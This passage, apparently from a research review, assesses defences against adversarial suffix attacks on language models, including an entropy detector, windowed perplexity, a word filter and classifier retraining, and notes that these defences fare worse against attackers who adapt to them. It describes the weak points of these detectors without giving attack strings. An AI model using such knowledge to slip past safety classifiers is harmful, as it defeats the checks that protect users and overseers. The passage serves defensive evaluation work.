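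Performance on unfamiliar attacks is less certain. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without examples from one attack method and then tested on that method, average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49. Much of this drop probably comes from the test, which used at most 312 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, so false alarms lowered F1 more. But windowed perplexity scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher under the same conditions, so the entropy detector lost its advantage.

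It is also unclear whether the detector would find LinkPrompt's triggers. The running total has little time to grow over five tokens, and a RoBERTa classifier has no system prompt to provide a baseline. A developer could run a separate text-generating model over each input, but would need another way to set the baseline.

### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 defences did much worse against attackers who adapted to them than in tests with fixed attacks, although it describes current gradient-based methods as still unreliable.

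By that standard, both tests of the word filter are easy. Xu and Wang call their filter an "adaptive defense", but only the defender adapted, since the attacker could not search again with the filter in place. The entropy benchmark included some suffixes designed to evade Llama-Guard but none designed to evade the entropy detector. Arockiaraj and colleagues' retraining came closer to an adaptive test, because each round included a new search on the updated classifier. But the attacker always used the same search method and aimed for the same label, so a classifier could pass this test and still be vulnerable to a different search.
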